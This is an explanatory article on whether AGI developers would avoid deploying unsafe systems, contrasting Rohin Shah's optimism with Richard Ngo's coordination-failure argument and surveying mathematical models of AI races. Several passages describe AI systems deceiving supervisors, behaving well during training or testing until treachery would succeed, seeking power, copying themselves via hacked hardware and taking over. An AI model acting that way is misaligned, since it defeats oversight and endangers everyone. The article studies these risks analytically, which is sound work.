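# Richard Ngo's argument that coordination failure could lead developers to deploy unsafe AGI

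## The case that developers will be careful, 2019

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that performs about as well as humans, or better, across a wide range of tasks. Some people who study its risks fear that a company or government will deploy a dangerous system. A common reply, the prudence objection, is that developers will not deploy unsafe AGI because they would see the danger and would share in the harm. Richard Ngo, a former research engineer at the AI company DeepMind, briefly argued against relying on this in *AGI safety from first principles* (2020), saying that people should not count on developers and governments to coordinate well enough to prevent a disaster. A coordination failure happens when everyone ends up worse off because no party can rely on the others to hold back.

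Ngo's report defends what he calls the "second species" argument, that humans control the Earth because of their intelligence and could lose that control to something more intelligent. The argument has four steps. Ngo sees a significant chance that, without a concerted effort to prevent it, people will build AIs much more intelligent than humans, these AIs will be autonomous agents with large-scale goals, those goals will be misaligned with what people want, and the AIs will then gain control of humanity's future. The dispute about whether developers will be careful concerns the last step. In his conclusion, Ngo says he is more confident in this step than in any other except the first.

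Greater intelligence is not enough by itself to take over the world. Ngo doubts that one modern human could take over the Stone Age world with only present-day knowledge, and he notes that people in power usually act when they see themselves losing it. He thinks whether humans stay in control depends on how fast AI develops, how well people understand the systems, how tightly they constrain them and how well they coordinate. Speed here means the length of takeoff, the period in which AI goes from human-level to far beyond human ability. Deployment means putting a trained system to use, either by releasing it to the public or by using it inside the company. These terms are all imprecise. In *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, Ngo told Filan (2022) that even his definition of AGI was not very precise, since nobody yet understands in detail what general intelligence is.

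### Shah's argument

In 2019, a year before Ngo's report, Rohin Shah made the case that developers would be careful. He was then a PhD student at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley. The research group AI Impacts, which was looking for arguments that AI would be safe by default, interviewed him on 6 August and published the transcript that October as *Conversation with Rohin Shah*. Ngo's passage on coordination, posted on 28 September 2020, does not name Shah.

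Shah started from the expectation that AI would improve gradually, though not necessarily slowly. He expected a system twice as capable as a human to come before one three times as capable, and that one before a system four times as capable. He thought it unlikely that the world would have a system twice as capable as a human for a few months until someone suddenly deployed one 10,000 times as capable as a human.

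If progress is gradual, systems should fail in survivable ways before they fail in ways that kill everyone. Shah could hardly imagine a route to extinction that did not involve an AI deceiving people, because people would switch off a system whose plans they could see. He would therefore be very surprised if no weaker system had tried to deceive anyone earlier, with less at stake. Such an attempt would be a warning sign, because the same misbehaviour would be catastrophic in a stronger system. His interviewers wondered whether developers might wrongly blame the failure on unfamiliar inputs. Shah thought it would be strange if a system deliberately hid information and nobody looked into why, though he admitted he had no particular argument to rule it out. He also suspected, with less confidence, that more capable systems would be easier to inspect, because they would come to use human concepts.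 A researcher might, for example, find a part of the network that responds to deception.

Shah claimed that researchers would learn from failures and fix the underlying cause, rather than just patch the surface problem and redeploy. He expected several people to disagree with this particular claim, and he was not sure why their intuitions differed from his.

Shah's example was fairness. Someone noticed that AI systems were not particularly fair, and a lot of research followed. Companies kept deploying the systems in the meantime, and Shah thought they were right to, because the benefits outweighed the harm. He put it more bluntly some months later, in the comments on his newsletter issue *Why AI risk might be solved without additional intervention from longtermists* (2020), writing that nobody thinks the problem of bias is solved, and that people keep deploying biased systems because the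 downside is smaller than the upside.

The fairness example supports less than Shah needs. It shows that a known defect attracts research, but not that researchers remove the cause, and developers kept using biased systems while knowing what was wrong with them. On Shah's account, developers decide whether to deploy by comparing costs and benefits, and a risk of extinction should lead them not to deploy. Fairness is a poor test of that claim because biased systems mostly harm people other than those who deploy them, so the developers have no need to protect themselves. The harm from bias could also be measured, whereas a developer deciding whether to deploy AGI would have to weigh a harm that had not yet happened.

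Shah answered this last difficulty by arguing that whether people ignore a problem depends on how bad it would be and how compelling the evidence is. He asked a critic to imagine extremely compelling evidence that any AI system using more than a certain amount of computing power would kill everyone, which he thought surely nobody would ignore. In his view, AI's existing problems were real but not that bad, while the long-term dangers would be very bad but were not obviously real. If those dangers are real, he expected better evidence to turn up and people to then take them seriously. The objection therefore depends on the evidence arriving before the dangerous system does and convincing whoever is in a position to deploy it.

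The critic had given a less flattering example. When a new kind of image generator began producing striking pictures, researchers largely dropped the measure on which it scored badly and adopted others, even though the generator was leaving out whole classes of image. Later work patched this fault but did not eliminate it. Shah agreed that machine-learning researchers often behave this way, but said they do so only when the results don't immediately matter. He would find an example of a makeshift fix that had done real damage much more compelling.

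Shah expected institutions to be careful because human extinction would be just as bad for the institution that builds the AI as for everyone else.

### Competitive pressure

Asya Bergal, one of the interviewers, raised with Shah the worry that pressure to perform might push people to build more powerful AI despite safety failures. Shah said this seemed "somewhat untrue".

Shah gave the reasoning most clearly in the newsletter. A developer who races a little faster gets a little more power over the future and makes extinction a little more likely, which is a bad trade from that developer's own point of view. Caution is then a Nash equilibrium, a state in which no party can do better by changing its own conduct alone. The notation is not Shah's, but the trade is easy to write down. Let *g* be what the extra power is worth to the developer, *ε* the added probability of extinction and *L* the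 loss that the developer would suffer from it. Racing pays only if

*g* > *εL*.

Shah's claim is that *g* is small and *L* enormous.

Shah also rejected the comparison with mutually assured destruction, the doctrine that nuclear powers deter one another because a full-scale war would destroy both sides. He told AI Impacts that with nuclear weapons you need to be able to hurt the other side, whereas an AI catastrophe hits you too. This puzzled a reader of Bergal's post announcing the interview, since nuclear war also destroys both sides. Shah conceded that he had explained it badly. He then argued that a country that uses a nuclear weapon against a rival without one destroys the rival and is itself unharmed. That one-sided advantage starts the race, and the standoff comes later, once both sides are armed. A misaligned AI gives no such advantage, because a single deployment destroys everyone,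 including the deployer.

The reader accepted this and pointed out that the reassurance now depended on no race starting. Shah agreed. His restated argument seems right about a system its developer knows is misaligned. It is weaker where the developer thinks the system is probably safe. The developer can then expect a one-sided gain in money or power from deploying it, and may have misjudged *ε*.

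Shah also doubted that anyone could win a race to AGI at a definite moment, because capabilities keep improving. One developer can be ahead of another, which shifts the balance of power somewhat, but the race never ends unless someone gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could take control of the world. He would be surprised if the first human-level AI gave anyone something close to that. A commenter on Bergal's post, who had debated this with Shah in private messages, drew the opposite lesson and argued that if a race has no end, the racers never feel free to slow down and test for safety. The nuclear powers, in the commenter's example, kept building weapons for decades because each feared for the ones it already had. Shah said the point about safety seemed right. This is a real concession, because it means that an endless race can discourage safety testing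 even though it also makes speeding up less valuable.

Shah imagined that the United States and China had somehow both come to believe that whoever reached AGI first "just wins the universe". He would be a bit worried in that case, but he thought extinction would still be worse than losing, which should make both sides take much less risk. He did not expect anyone to race with literally no thought to safety. Another reader agreed but still expected governments to accept far more risk than they should, because most of the harm from extinction falls on others. Even China or India would bear less than half of the deaths in the present generation, most countries would bear less than 1%, and future generations have no say. In the terms used above, a government counts only a fraction of the total *L*. Shah did not dispute this and said it was why he worked on the problem, but he maintained that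 a risk can be much higher than it should be without being high.

The commenter from the private messages argued that developers may notice deception early but wrongly believe they have fixed it, and that only one person in charge of a big team has to make this mistake and deploy. Shah replied that shareholders, governments, laws, public opinion and the rest of the team all constrain such a person. He added that one person would rarely have both the money and the technical knowledge, so at least two people would have to agree. He thought this made the scenario less likely than the commenter supposed, but did not rule it out.

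### The 90% estimate

Bergal asked Shah how likely it was that things would go well by default, without extra safety research from people like those in the room. Shah said 80 to 90%, then settled on 90%, though he remarked that this felt far too confident. The estimate covers only the chance that AI will not cause human extinction by optimising against humans, meaning by pursuing its own goals in conflict with them. It excludes deliberate misuse and indirect dangers, such as AI making nuclear war more likely. It also assumes no additional intervention by current longtermists, who give great weight to the long-run future and did much of the early work on AI risk. Shah imagined the field of AI safety vanishing while its past results and other conscientious AI researchers remained.

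He asked readers of Bergal's post not to take the figure too seriously. On another day he might have said 80% or 95%, though probably not 70% or 99%. The figure was optimistic only by the standards of his field. He guessed that the typical researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group known for its pessimism, would put the risk at around 50%, and he thought someone who cared about everyone equally would want it below 1%.

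AI Impacts found three other researchers with similar views: Paul Christiano, Robin Hanson and Adam Gleave. According to Shah's summary, all three expected machine-learning researchers to try to fix the problem as evidence of it grew. Christiano added that people might coordinate not to build dangerous systems, because nobody wants an unaligned one. Gleave said he would be more worried if he saw more of an arms race.

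Shah's optimism depends most on progress being gradual. If the best AI went from below human level to far smarter than any human within a week, he put the chance of doom at 70%, perhaps more, against roughly 10% overall. He trusted this number even less than his others because he could not really picture such a world. Developers would have no series of small failures to learn from, and their wish to survive would help little if they had no time to see what they had built. He later wrote that he should probably add about five percentage points to his overall estimate of the risk to allow for a sudden jump.

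According to the newsletter, he would also have worried more if racing a little faster made a decisive strategic advantage much more likely, or if powerful AI arrived while people still disagreed about whether the danger was real. Later in 2020, Ngo gave reasons to expect the second situation.

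## Ngo's argument that coordination may fail, 2020 to 2022

Ngo's argument about coordination takes up two short paragraphs of *AGI safety from first principles*, at the end of a chapter called "Control". His conclusion is modest. He warns people not to rely on coordination by default, but he does not say that it will fail, and he gives no probability. Together with his remarks on deployment just before, the reasoning comes to four premises:

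1. An AGI would be safer under tight limits, but a competitive market makes such limits less likely.
2. The world has not coordinated well enough to prevent global warming, even though the problem is well documented and worsens gradually.
3. It is much harder to work out the future danger of AGI from the way AI behaves today.
4. Until somebody solves the technical safety problems, developers will have strong short-term economic reasons to ignore the lack of safety guarantees, since the dangers in question are speculative and lie in the future.

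If all four hold, some developer may well deploy an unsafe system, because it would benefit from doing so and the evidence of danger is too unclear to persuade everyone to hold back.

### Limits on deployment

Ngo calls the safer option constrained deployment, which means running a system under tight limits, such as secure hardware and a short list of permitted actions. He explains its value by returning to the modern human in the Stone Age, who could be in only one place at a time, could not send messages quickly, would be easy to injure and would have almost no infrastructure to use. An AGI would face none of these limits by default. Running a system takes far less computing power than training it, so whoever had trained an AGI could easily run many copies. A misaligned superintelligence with internet access could also buy or hack hardware and make thousands of copies of itself.

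Ngo thought it would be significantly safer to let an AGI take only pre-approved actions, such as answering questions. But judging by the trends of 2020, he found it more plausible that almost everyone would have an AGI personal assistant on their phone. He does not spell out the commercial reasoning, but presumably a company whose assistant can only answer questions would lose customers to one whose assistant can also act for them.

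Ngo had circulated a draft and later published many of the comments on it as *Commentary on AGI Safety from First Principles*. Adam Gleave, one of the optimists whom AI Impacts had interviewed, thought the passage on deployment described a world with only a few developers. He suggested that developers might instead release their systems as open source. Ngo replied that the importance of open-source systems depended on how close they came to the best ones. In a fast-moving field, a version two years behind might be irrelevant, and companies had strong economic reasons not to give their best work away. Gleave pointed to researchers' habit of publishing and the difficulty of preventing leaks, and was not sure which tendency would prevail.

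Limits on a dangerous system protect people only if everyone who can run it accepts them. A handful of companies might agree to limits, but once anyone can run the system, their agreement no longer covers the people running it.

### The comparison with global warming

Ngo cites only one failure of coordination, global warming. He reasons that if governments have done too little about a danger that scientists can measure, people should not expect them to do better with one that is much harder to model.

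Coordination on climate has partly failed. Governments have made pledges, but one problem is that they do not keep them. In *Making and breaking promises*, Baker and Roser (2024) ask whether a country must bring its policies into line with its climate pledges. They cite a 2023 synthesis report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which found that countries' current policies fell short of their commitments. An agreement to develop AGI carefully could fail in the same way if every party signed it but some did not comply.

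Ngo returned to the comparison with two co-authors, Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann, in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022). They note that people have likened stopping AI labs and countries from racing to international climate regulation. Both are a tragedy of the commons, in which each party gains by using up something they all share. Ngo and his co-authors think cooperation would be more viable if developers could prove facts about a system's training without revealing their code or data, for example through a tamper-evident log kept by the chips themselves. Such tools would help with broken agreements, but they would not persuade anyone to make an agreement.

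The analogy with global warming is weakest on who suffers the harm. A country that burns coal gets the whole benefit and bears a small part of the damage, and no single power station causes a catastrophe. A developer who deploys a misaligned AGI might cause the entire catastrophe and die in it. This was Shah's main argument in 2019, and the analogy does not rebut it. Also, nearly everyone uses fossil fuels, while only a few organisations may be able to build the most advanced AI, which on Ngo's own account should make agreement easier.

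How much these differences matter depends on the kind of disaster, and Ngo describes two in the same chapter. In the first, from Paul Christiano, AGIs gradually gain influence as people give them control of companies and institutions, until society could no longer recover if many automated systems failed together. Each deployment adds only a little to the danger, so a developer can reason much as a coal-burning country does. In the second, from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, a single AGI makes technological breakthroughs and seizes control of the world. Because one deployment causes the whole disaster, the developer's fear for its own survival should influence its decision much more. Ngo does not draw this distinction when he discusses coordination, but the climate comparison fits the gradual disaster far better than the sudden one.

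His claim that AGI's danger is harder to foresee than global warming got some support from another exchange about the draft. Daniel Kokotajlo, who works on AI forecasting, brought up an analogy from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which most astronomers believe they can see signs of alien life, some of it heading for Earth. Kokotajlo thought the world would react strongly to that, and was puzzled that it did not react the same way to AI. Shah answered that two sentences are enough to make a compelling case for the danger from aliens, and that nobody could yet do the same for AI. He added that people can design an AGI to be safe, which they cannot do with aliens. Jaan Tallinn, a funder of AI safety research, suggested that humans have well-developed intuitions about hostile tribes, but that most people, including many AI researchers, still put AI in the same class as "big rocks".

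### What would make coordination easier

Ngo expects it to be much easier to build a consensus if takeoff lasts decades than if it lasts weeks or months, especially if weaker systems give clear warning signs. He thinks much also depends on which organizations lead development, because governments, companies and nonprofits will differ in how they respond to safety concerns, how cooperative they are and how well they can keep a system under tight limits. The more leading developers there are, the harder it will be for them to coordinate.

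Ngo was unsure how long takeoff would last. After a long period of development, game-playing systems such as AlphaGo had gone quickly from the level of a top amateur to beyond any human, which suggested a short takeoff. But computing power grows fairly steadily, and the many researchers competing to build general abilities into AI are unlikely to leave an easy route to a sudden jump undiscovered. Replying to the philosopher William MacAskill in the comments on the draft, Ngo called a takeoff of less than a decade fairly plausible. He did not think his arguments would depend very much on whether it was closer to a month or to a decade. He therefore took seriously a takeoff shorter than the decades-long one that would help most with coordination.

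Visible misbehaviour may not come in time either. Ngo agrees that if systems slightly less intelligent than humans keep trying to deceive their supervisors, people will have clear evidence that more intelligent ones would do the same. But by the time a system realises that treachery is an option, it might also realise that it would not work yet. It would then behave well, and people might see no warning sign until an AI expected its treachery to succeed.

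This is the most direct challenge in the chapter to Shah's expectation that small deceptions would come before large ones. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* describes how it could come about. A system that has misaligned goals and understands that it is in training has reason to behave well, because its supervisors will then be more likely to trust and deploy it, and training will be less likely to change its goals. This still depends on weaker systems judging their chances well. A system that overrated its ability to deceive people would try too early and fail, giving the kind of warning Shah was counting on. So Ngo and Shah disagree partly about how well AIs will estimate their own abilities before they become dangerous.

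Researchers could in principle find a treacherous plan by examining the system before it acts. Ngo notes that they can read every connection in an artificial neural network directly, which nobody can do with a brain. But he worries that if the leading systems change rapidly, research on interpreting older ones may soon be obsolete.

Ngo also gives some reasons for optimism. He argues that takeover is hard because people in power usually resist it. He also argues that problems become much easier to reason about as they become concrete, and that people may then spot solutions nobody has thought of yet.

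Kokotajlo was less sure that takeover is hard. He pointed out that Hernán Cortés and Francisco Pizarro had each conquered an empire with a tiny force. Max Daniel, another commenter, replied that beyond a certain point others start to coordinate against a conqueror. Kokotajlo thought the conquistadors had avoided this by inserting themselves into the existing power structure, so that the empire's own institutions worked for them. That would be a problem for Ngo's point about people in power, which covers only those who see their positions eroding. Executives who hand more decisions to a profitable AI may believe they are gaining power.

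### Garfinkel's objection

The AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel questioned the premise about economic incentives. It was unclear to him that developers would have strong reasons to ignore missing safety guarantees. Governments seemed fairly wary of autonomous cars and weapons, and most were not racing to get them into use. Even without large safety concerns, he thought, countries are often surprisingly slow to take up useful technologies that might be disruptive. He gave three cases:

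- A self-driving Uber car killed one person, and this seemed to slow the whole effort to get such cars into use, although ordinary crashes killed about 30,000 people a year in the United States.
- The US Air Force was very slow to adopt drones, despite their obvious usefulness, because switching to them would have disrupted the organisation.
- Some countries, including China, failed to industrialise for a very long time, which severely harmed their national interests.

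The published thread contains no reply from Ngo, who kept the sentence about incentives in the final report.

The Uber crash resembles AGI most closely, because companies stood to gain a great deal from a product whose safety they could not guarantee. Garfinkel could easily imagine large regulatory barriers if such crashes had continued and the cars had proved deadlier than human drivers. But people became more cautious after a death they could see and attribute to the car. Ngo also expects visible failures to make coordination easier, so the case supports his conditions as much as Garfinkel's objection. It does not show how companies or governments treat a danger that has not hurt anyone. Uber had already put its car on the road before people became more cautious, and carmakers can survive many fatal crashes and learn from them.

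The Air Force is a poorer comparison because it held back mainly to protect its own ways of working, not out of fear of an accident. A company set up to build AI has no such reason to resist it. The case still suggests that customers may be slow to adopt AGI, which would give everyone more time, and that a government project might move more slowly than its rivals fear.

China's late industrialisation may even help Ngo's argument. Other countries industrialised anyway, and China suffered for being late. Leaders who remember that may be more eager to keep up next time. Garfinkel's cases show that not everyone rushes to take an opportunity for profit or power, but preventing a disaster would require every developer capable of causing one to be slow.

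A reader of the published chapter thought Ngo was too optimistic. This reader thought people could count on active conflict, because each side will assume that its rival will act first if it doesn't. Each side would enlist AGIs as allies against other humans and rush to deploy them, removing limits and accepting risks that it otherwise would not. It might even be right to think that a rival's aims are further from its own than an imperfectly aligned AGI's. To someone who believes that, losing to a human rival may look almost as bad as losing control to the AI, which makes the prudence objection much weaker.

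### "We just won't do it"

Daniel Filan raised the prudence objection with Ngo in a 2022 interview for the AXRP podcast, when Ngo was working on governance and forecasting at OpenAI. Filan suggested that things might be fine "because we just won't do it".

Ngo replied that the core problem is that people do not understand what they are doing when they build AI, at least not as well as engineers understand an aeroplane or a rocket. Developers set up a training process and let it run, and that process determines much of the system's design. They could experiment until they understood the results better, but with a technology this powerful they might have only months or years to do so. On this account, even a careful developer might deploy a dangerous system because it could not tell that the system was dangerous.

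Filan objected that at some point, somebody who has heard good arguments that AGI is dangerous, and who knows that they don't understand it, will deploy it anyway. He asked whether that wasn't irrational.

One answer, Ngo said, is that such people don't really believe the arguments. Warnings about behaviour unlike anything earlier systems have shown are easy to dismiss. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, had learned to do new tasks from a few examples in a prompt, even though it seems "a little bit crazy", in Ngo's words, that making a system larger without changing its basic algorithms should give it new kinds of ability. Later in the interview he said many AI researchers were cautious about abstract arguments with large implications, and to some extent rightly, because such arguments can easily fool people.

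His other answer was competition. Developers may fear an economic or geopolitical rival, and people who worry about getting to a powerful technology first will cut corners. He admitted that such large matters were hard to discuss decades in advance, and claimed only that an argument of this general kind was compelling.

Both answers affect whether Shah's condition for racing, *g* > *εL*, appears to hold. Developers who reject the arguments will estimate the added risk *ε* as close to zero, so racing will look worthwhile to them even if the loss *L* is enormous and they care about their own survival. Competition can lower *ε* even for developers who understand the technology correctly, because if a rival is going to deploy an equally dangerous system anyway, one developer's restraint removes little of the total risk. Ngo did not use these terms, though formal models of racing follow similar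 reasoning.

### Slow governments and the COVID comparison

Ngo expected a noticeable build-up before AGI, but could not say whether it would last more than a couple of years. He was concerned with whether this would give AI researchers and governments enough time to change course. He told Filan that it took decades for the world to start taking global warming seriously, and that even with the coronavirus it took months or years to shift people's thinking. He saw no reason to expect people to react fast enough unless they prepared in advance.

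Others have drawn nearly the opposite lesson from the pandemic. Pelopidas and Verschuren, in *What COVID Can Teach Us About Climate and Nuclear Policies*, argue that it revealed how much power states can mobilise, since governments rapidly adopted measures that people had thought impossible, including severe restrictions on movement in liberal democracies. A commenter on Nate Soares's post *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* similarly thought COVID should not count as proof that governments are hopeless, because they had acted strongly in other cases. Think Global Health contrasts the poor collective response to COVID and climate change with the wide-ranging response to Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and asks whether democracies are better prepared to counter military threats.

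A fast response after harm has begun is compatible with Ngo's point that people are slow to change their minds. Lockdowns began once the virus was spreading and people could count the dead. A similarly fast response to AGI would help if a serious but survivable accident came first, but would be of little use if the first unmistakable harm were a takeover.

Near the end of the interview, Ngo said he could not yet tell whether COVID would become a warning that made everyone pay attention to engineered pandemics, or whether people would dismiss it and move on. He wanted to know why people act on some warning signs and dismiss others, and thought too few people were studying this for AI.

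Ngo was also more hopeful about governments than readers of his 2020 chapter might expect. Filan had asked about a "pivotal act", a drastic step taken with an early AGI to end the danger from later ones. Yudkowsky's example was melting every GPU, the type of chip on which developers train AI. Ngo doubted that anything so dramatic would be necessary. He thought that the presence of many highly capable AIs would prompt governments to take the risk more seriously, and that the measures needed to slow development might not be so different from existing ones. As precedents, he cited the global monitoring of uranium and its enrichment, which is meant to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and the cultural pressure against nuclear power. He found it plausible that the world would handle the problem as it recognized its scale.

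The uranium precedent shows that states can monitor a dangerous technology for a long time, which the climate analogy alone might cast doubt on. But the danger of nuclear weapons was not speculative, whereas Ngo's worry about AGI is partly that the evidence may remain unclear until late. He was also cautious about his own optimism. Trying to explain his views on governance to Yudkowsky had shown him that they lacked much detail, and he told Filan that any optimism needed much more specific plans to support it.

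When asked how much of the problem was technical, Ngo attributed about 50% of his concern about existential risk from advanced AI to alignment, the problem of building systems that do what people intend. He attributed another 25% to governance failures related to alignment, and the last 25% to deliberate misuse or conflicts set off by major technological change. These percentages are shares of his concern, not estimates of how likely he thought a disaster was.

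## Later models and arguments about racing, 2021 to 2026

Shah and Ngo argued about whether competition could push developers into a disaster that would hurt all of them. Economists and political scientists have studied the same question with mathematical models, many of which build on an earlier one from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In that model, teams race to build the first powerful AI, and each team can get ahead by taking less care. The paper began as a technical report of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and was published in a journal in 2016.

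### The Armstrong model

Each team has a capability *c*, its skill at building AI, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, builds the first AI, which works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, or how much the team minds the rival winning. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

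Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the rival can win only by dropping its own safety below *s* − Δ, which gives it a payoff of just under *s* − Δ. Letting the leader win gives it (1 − *e*)*s*. Undercutting therefore pays when

*s* − Δ > (1 − *e*)*s*, or equivalently *s* > Δ/*e*.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without provoking this, so its safety level is the smaller of 1 and Δ/*e*.

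With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, safety is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. The leader's payoff is 0.4 and the rival's is 0.2. Both would prefer the leader to build its AI with total safety, which would give them 1 and 0.5. The result is a coordination failure because, if the leader tried that, the rival could cut its own safety to just under 0.8, win, and get almost 0.8 instead of 0.5. If enmity falls to 0.2, the rival no longer gains by cutting its safety, and the leader can be completely safe.

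The model includes Shah's point that extinction is as bad for the developer as for everyone else. A disaster is worth zero to every team, and no team prefers a disaster to losing. The teams still run a 60% risk because a small cut in safety can change who wins. Shah's condition for racing is *g* > *εL*, and he assumed that *g*, the gain from going slightly faster, is small. In this model, *g* can be most of the prize, while the added risk *ε* from each cut is tiny. The cuts add up as each team responds to the other's cuts with more of its own.

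If the teams are exactly level, the formula gives zero safety and certain disaster, which is hard to believe of teams that can foresee the outcome. This result follows from assumptions that Shah would reject, since he didn't expect the race to have a definite finish or a single winner. A narrow lead is worth much less if the runner-up keeps most of its position. The teams also choose their safety levels only once, so they cannot learn from small failures, whereas Shah was optimistic mainly because he expected developers to do so.

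### Knowing how close the rival is

Armstrong and colleagues concluded that teams run greater risks when they know more about each other. To compare cases, they drew each team's capability at random between zero and a maximum, *μ*. A high *μ* means that skill matters more than cutting corners. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Both teams know both |
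|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1, *μ* = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Enmity 0.5, *μ* = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Ignorance is safest in both rows. But the second row contradicts the paper's main conclusion, because teams are safer there when they know each other's capabilities as well as their own than when they know only their own. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak, and every team is weak when *μ* is low, while a team that knows both takes risks when the race is close.

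More competitors usually make matters worse. With five teams instead of two, the 42% in the first row rises to 67%.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. In their model, two states compete for a dangerous military technology, and the one with the better performance *k* (capability minus safety) will probably win but might not. State 1's chance of winning is

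1 / (1 + exp(−*m*(*k*₁ − *k*₂))),

where *m* is the decisiveness of the race. A performance lead of 0.5 wins 62% of the time when *m* is 1 and 95% of the time when *m* is 6. As *m* grows without limit the better performer always wins, and the result for known capabilities is the one Armstrong and colleagues found.

Whether the race is safer when states know each other's capabilities depends on how much luck affects the outcome. States that discover they are far apart compete less, while states that discover they are close cut corners. In the main example, with enmity of 0.9, the added corner-cutting outweighs the reduced competition only when *m* is above about 6. Below that, the race is safer if the states know each other's capabilities than if each knows only its own. This knowledge is therefore most dangerous when a small lead nearly settles the race, which Shah thought unlikely.

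The paper's historical cases fit this pattern loosely. In the 1950s the Soviet Union exaggerated its stock of long-range missiles, and the US Air Force believed the United States was far behind. When the Americans learned the truth in 1961, they had 40 missiles and the Soviets had 4. The launch of the satellite Sputnik in 1957, by contrast, showed everyone how far the Soviets had got, and the United States hurried to launch its own four months later. But both cases are much better evidence of how hard a country competed than of how much safety it gave up.

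Emery-Xu and colleagues also dropped the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. This made the race more dangerous, because a state benefits less from its own caution when its rival's carelessness can ruin it anyway. The result complicates Shah's argument, because a world with several AGIs and no single winner offers a smaller prize for coming first but also has more developers who could cause the catastrophe.

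*Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, models two states that can wait to deploy a technology until they understand it better. Each state always knows how advanced the other is, so the model does not test the effects of secrecy. A state that is behind waits until it catches up if it is only moderately hostile or not very capable. If it is both capable and very hostile, it risks deploying the technology while still behind, and the danger falls once it draws level, whereas in Armstrong's model a close race is always the most dangerous kind. The paper also finds that safety research can partly undo its own benefit, because rivals may respond to a safer technology by deploying versions they would otherwise have held back.

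### A race with no finish

The best test of Shah's complaint about the finish is a model in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026). In it, two firms can speed up, slow down or pause at any time, and neither ever wins. Each firm's profit grows with its own capability, at a rate *α*, and shrinks with its rival's, at a smaller rate *β*. Safety research advances at a fixed speed *v*, where 1 is a firm's top speed. Whenever the best AI is ahead of safety research, a disaster may strike and permanently end both firms' profits.

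The firms can race at full speed or pace themselves, which means keeping their AI level with safety research. Which of these is stable depends on *λ*, roughly the rate at which disaster threatens firms that race:

- If *λ* is below (1 − *v*)(*α* − *β*), the firms race, and they cannot sustain pacing.
- If *λ* is between (1 − *v*)(*α* − *β*) and (1 − *v*)*α*, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
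- If *λ* is above (1 − *v*)*α*, pacing is an equilibrium and all-out racing is not.

The lower limit is the extra growth in profit that each firm gets when both race. The upper limit is higher because a firm that slows to the speed of safety research while its rival keeps racing loses growth of (1 − *v*)*α*, and its rival's progress hurts it as much as before.

In one of the paper's examples, *α* is 2, *β* is 1 and *v* is one half, which puts the limits at 0.5 and 1. When *λ* is 0.9, both firms would earn more by pacing. But if its rival never slows down, a leader that slows down for a while earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 from racing. The leader therefore races to gain about 1.5%, although a race that never ends is certain to bring disaster eventually.

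Caution can thus be a Nash equilibrium, as Shah said, but over a wide range of risks so can racing. Which one occurs depends on what each firm expects the other to do, not on the harm they would share. The model understates the strength of the prudence objection in one respect, because its firms lose only their profits in a disaster, whereas real executives would also lose their lives. Fudenberg and Koh say that pacing would be easier if firms counted the wider harm. The model overstates the objection's strength in another respect, because it assumes that both firms know the risk. Executives who wrongly believe *λ* is low will think they are in the range where only racing makes sense, and Ngo expected the evidence to be unclear enough to make that mistake easy.

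In Fudenberg and Koh's model, pacing is harder to sustain at moderate levels of risk if firms can hide their best systems for some time before deploying them, because a firm that cheats can build up a lead before anyone notices. Openness generally helps these firms because they use information about rivals to catch cheating, whereas Armstrong's teams use it to decide how many corners to cut.

*Racing to Ruin* (2026), by the same two economists, models firms that can only stop for good and are unsure whether their rival would ever stop. If trust is low enough, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, detecting a rival's stop faster can at first make things worse, because each firm is tempted to keep going until it sees the other stop. Stopping early becomes stable again only when detection is faster still.

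In other recent models, developers can also race against their own interests. In Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn's *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), firms divide their resources between speed and safety. Once the market is large enough, they race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Splitting the same resources among more firms raises the risk, which agrees with Armstrong's result for five teams.

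*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) includes a simple game in which each player is either always safe or always unsafe. If the maximum risk of disaster is below about 52%, only unsafe development is stable. Between 52% and 92%, the players can settle on both being safe or both being unsafe, and above 92% only safe development is stable. These thresholds depend on the game's prizes. Disaster reduces only the unsafe player's own payoff, which should give players the strongest self-interested reason to be safe. Unsafe development can still be stable at high risk because a safe player facing an unsafe one gets almost nothing.

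### Why a dangerous system might look worth deploying

Most of these models assume that developers know how dangerous their systems are. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith paid more attention to what developers would see. He argued that a capable system that never seeks power against people's wishes might be much harder to build than one that does but still looks attractive to use. The power-seeking system might be extremely useful and behave well in every test, perhaps because it understands that it is being tested.

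Developers could deploy an unsafe AGI by mistake. They could also deploy it knowing there was some risk, because they would get much of the benefit while most of the harm fell on other people. Competition adds to the pressure to deploy, and as more developers become able to build such systems, it becomes more likely that at least one of them is reckless or overconfident. This could all happen even if nobody wanted a catastrophe or was indifferent to one.

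*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) extends the worry to governments, suggesting that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if they considered falling behind a rival unacceptable. This is a guess about psychology. In Armstrong's terms, it assumes that enmity between the great powers is close to 1.

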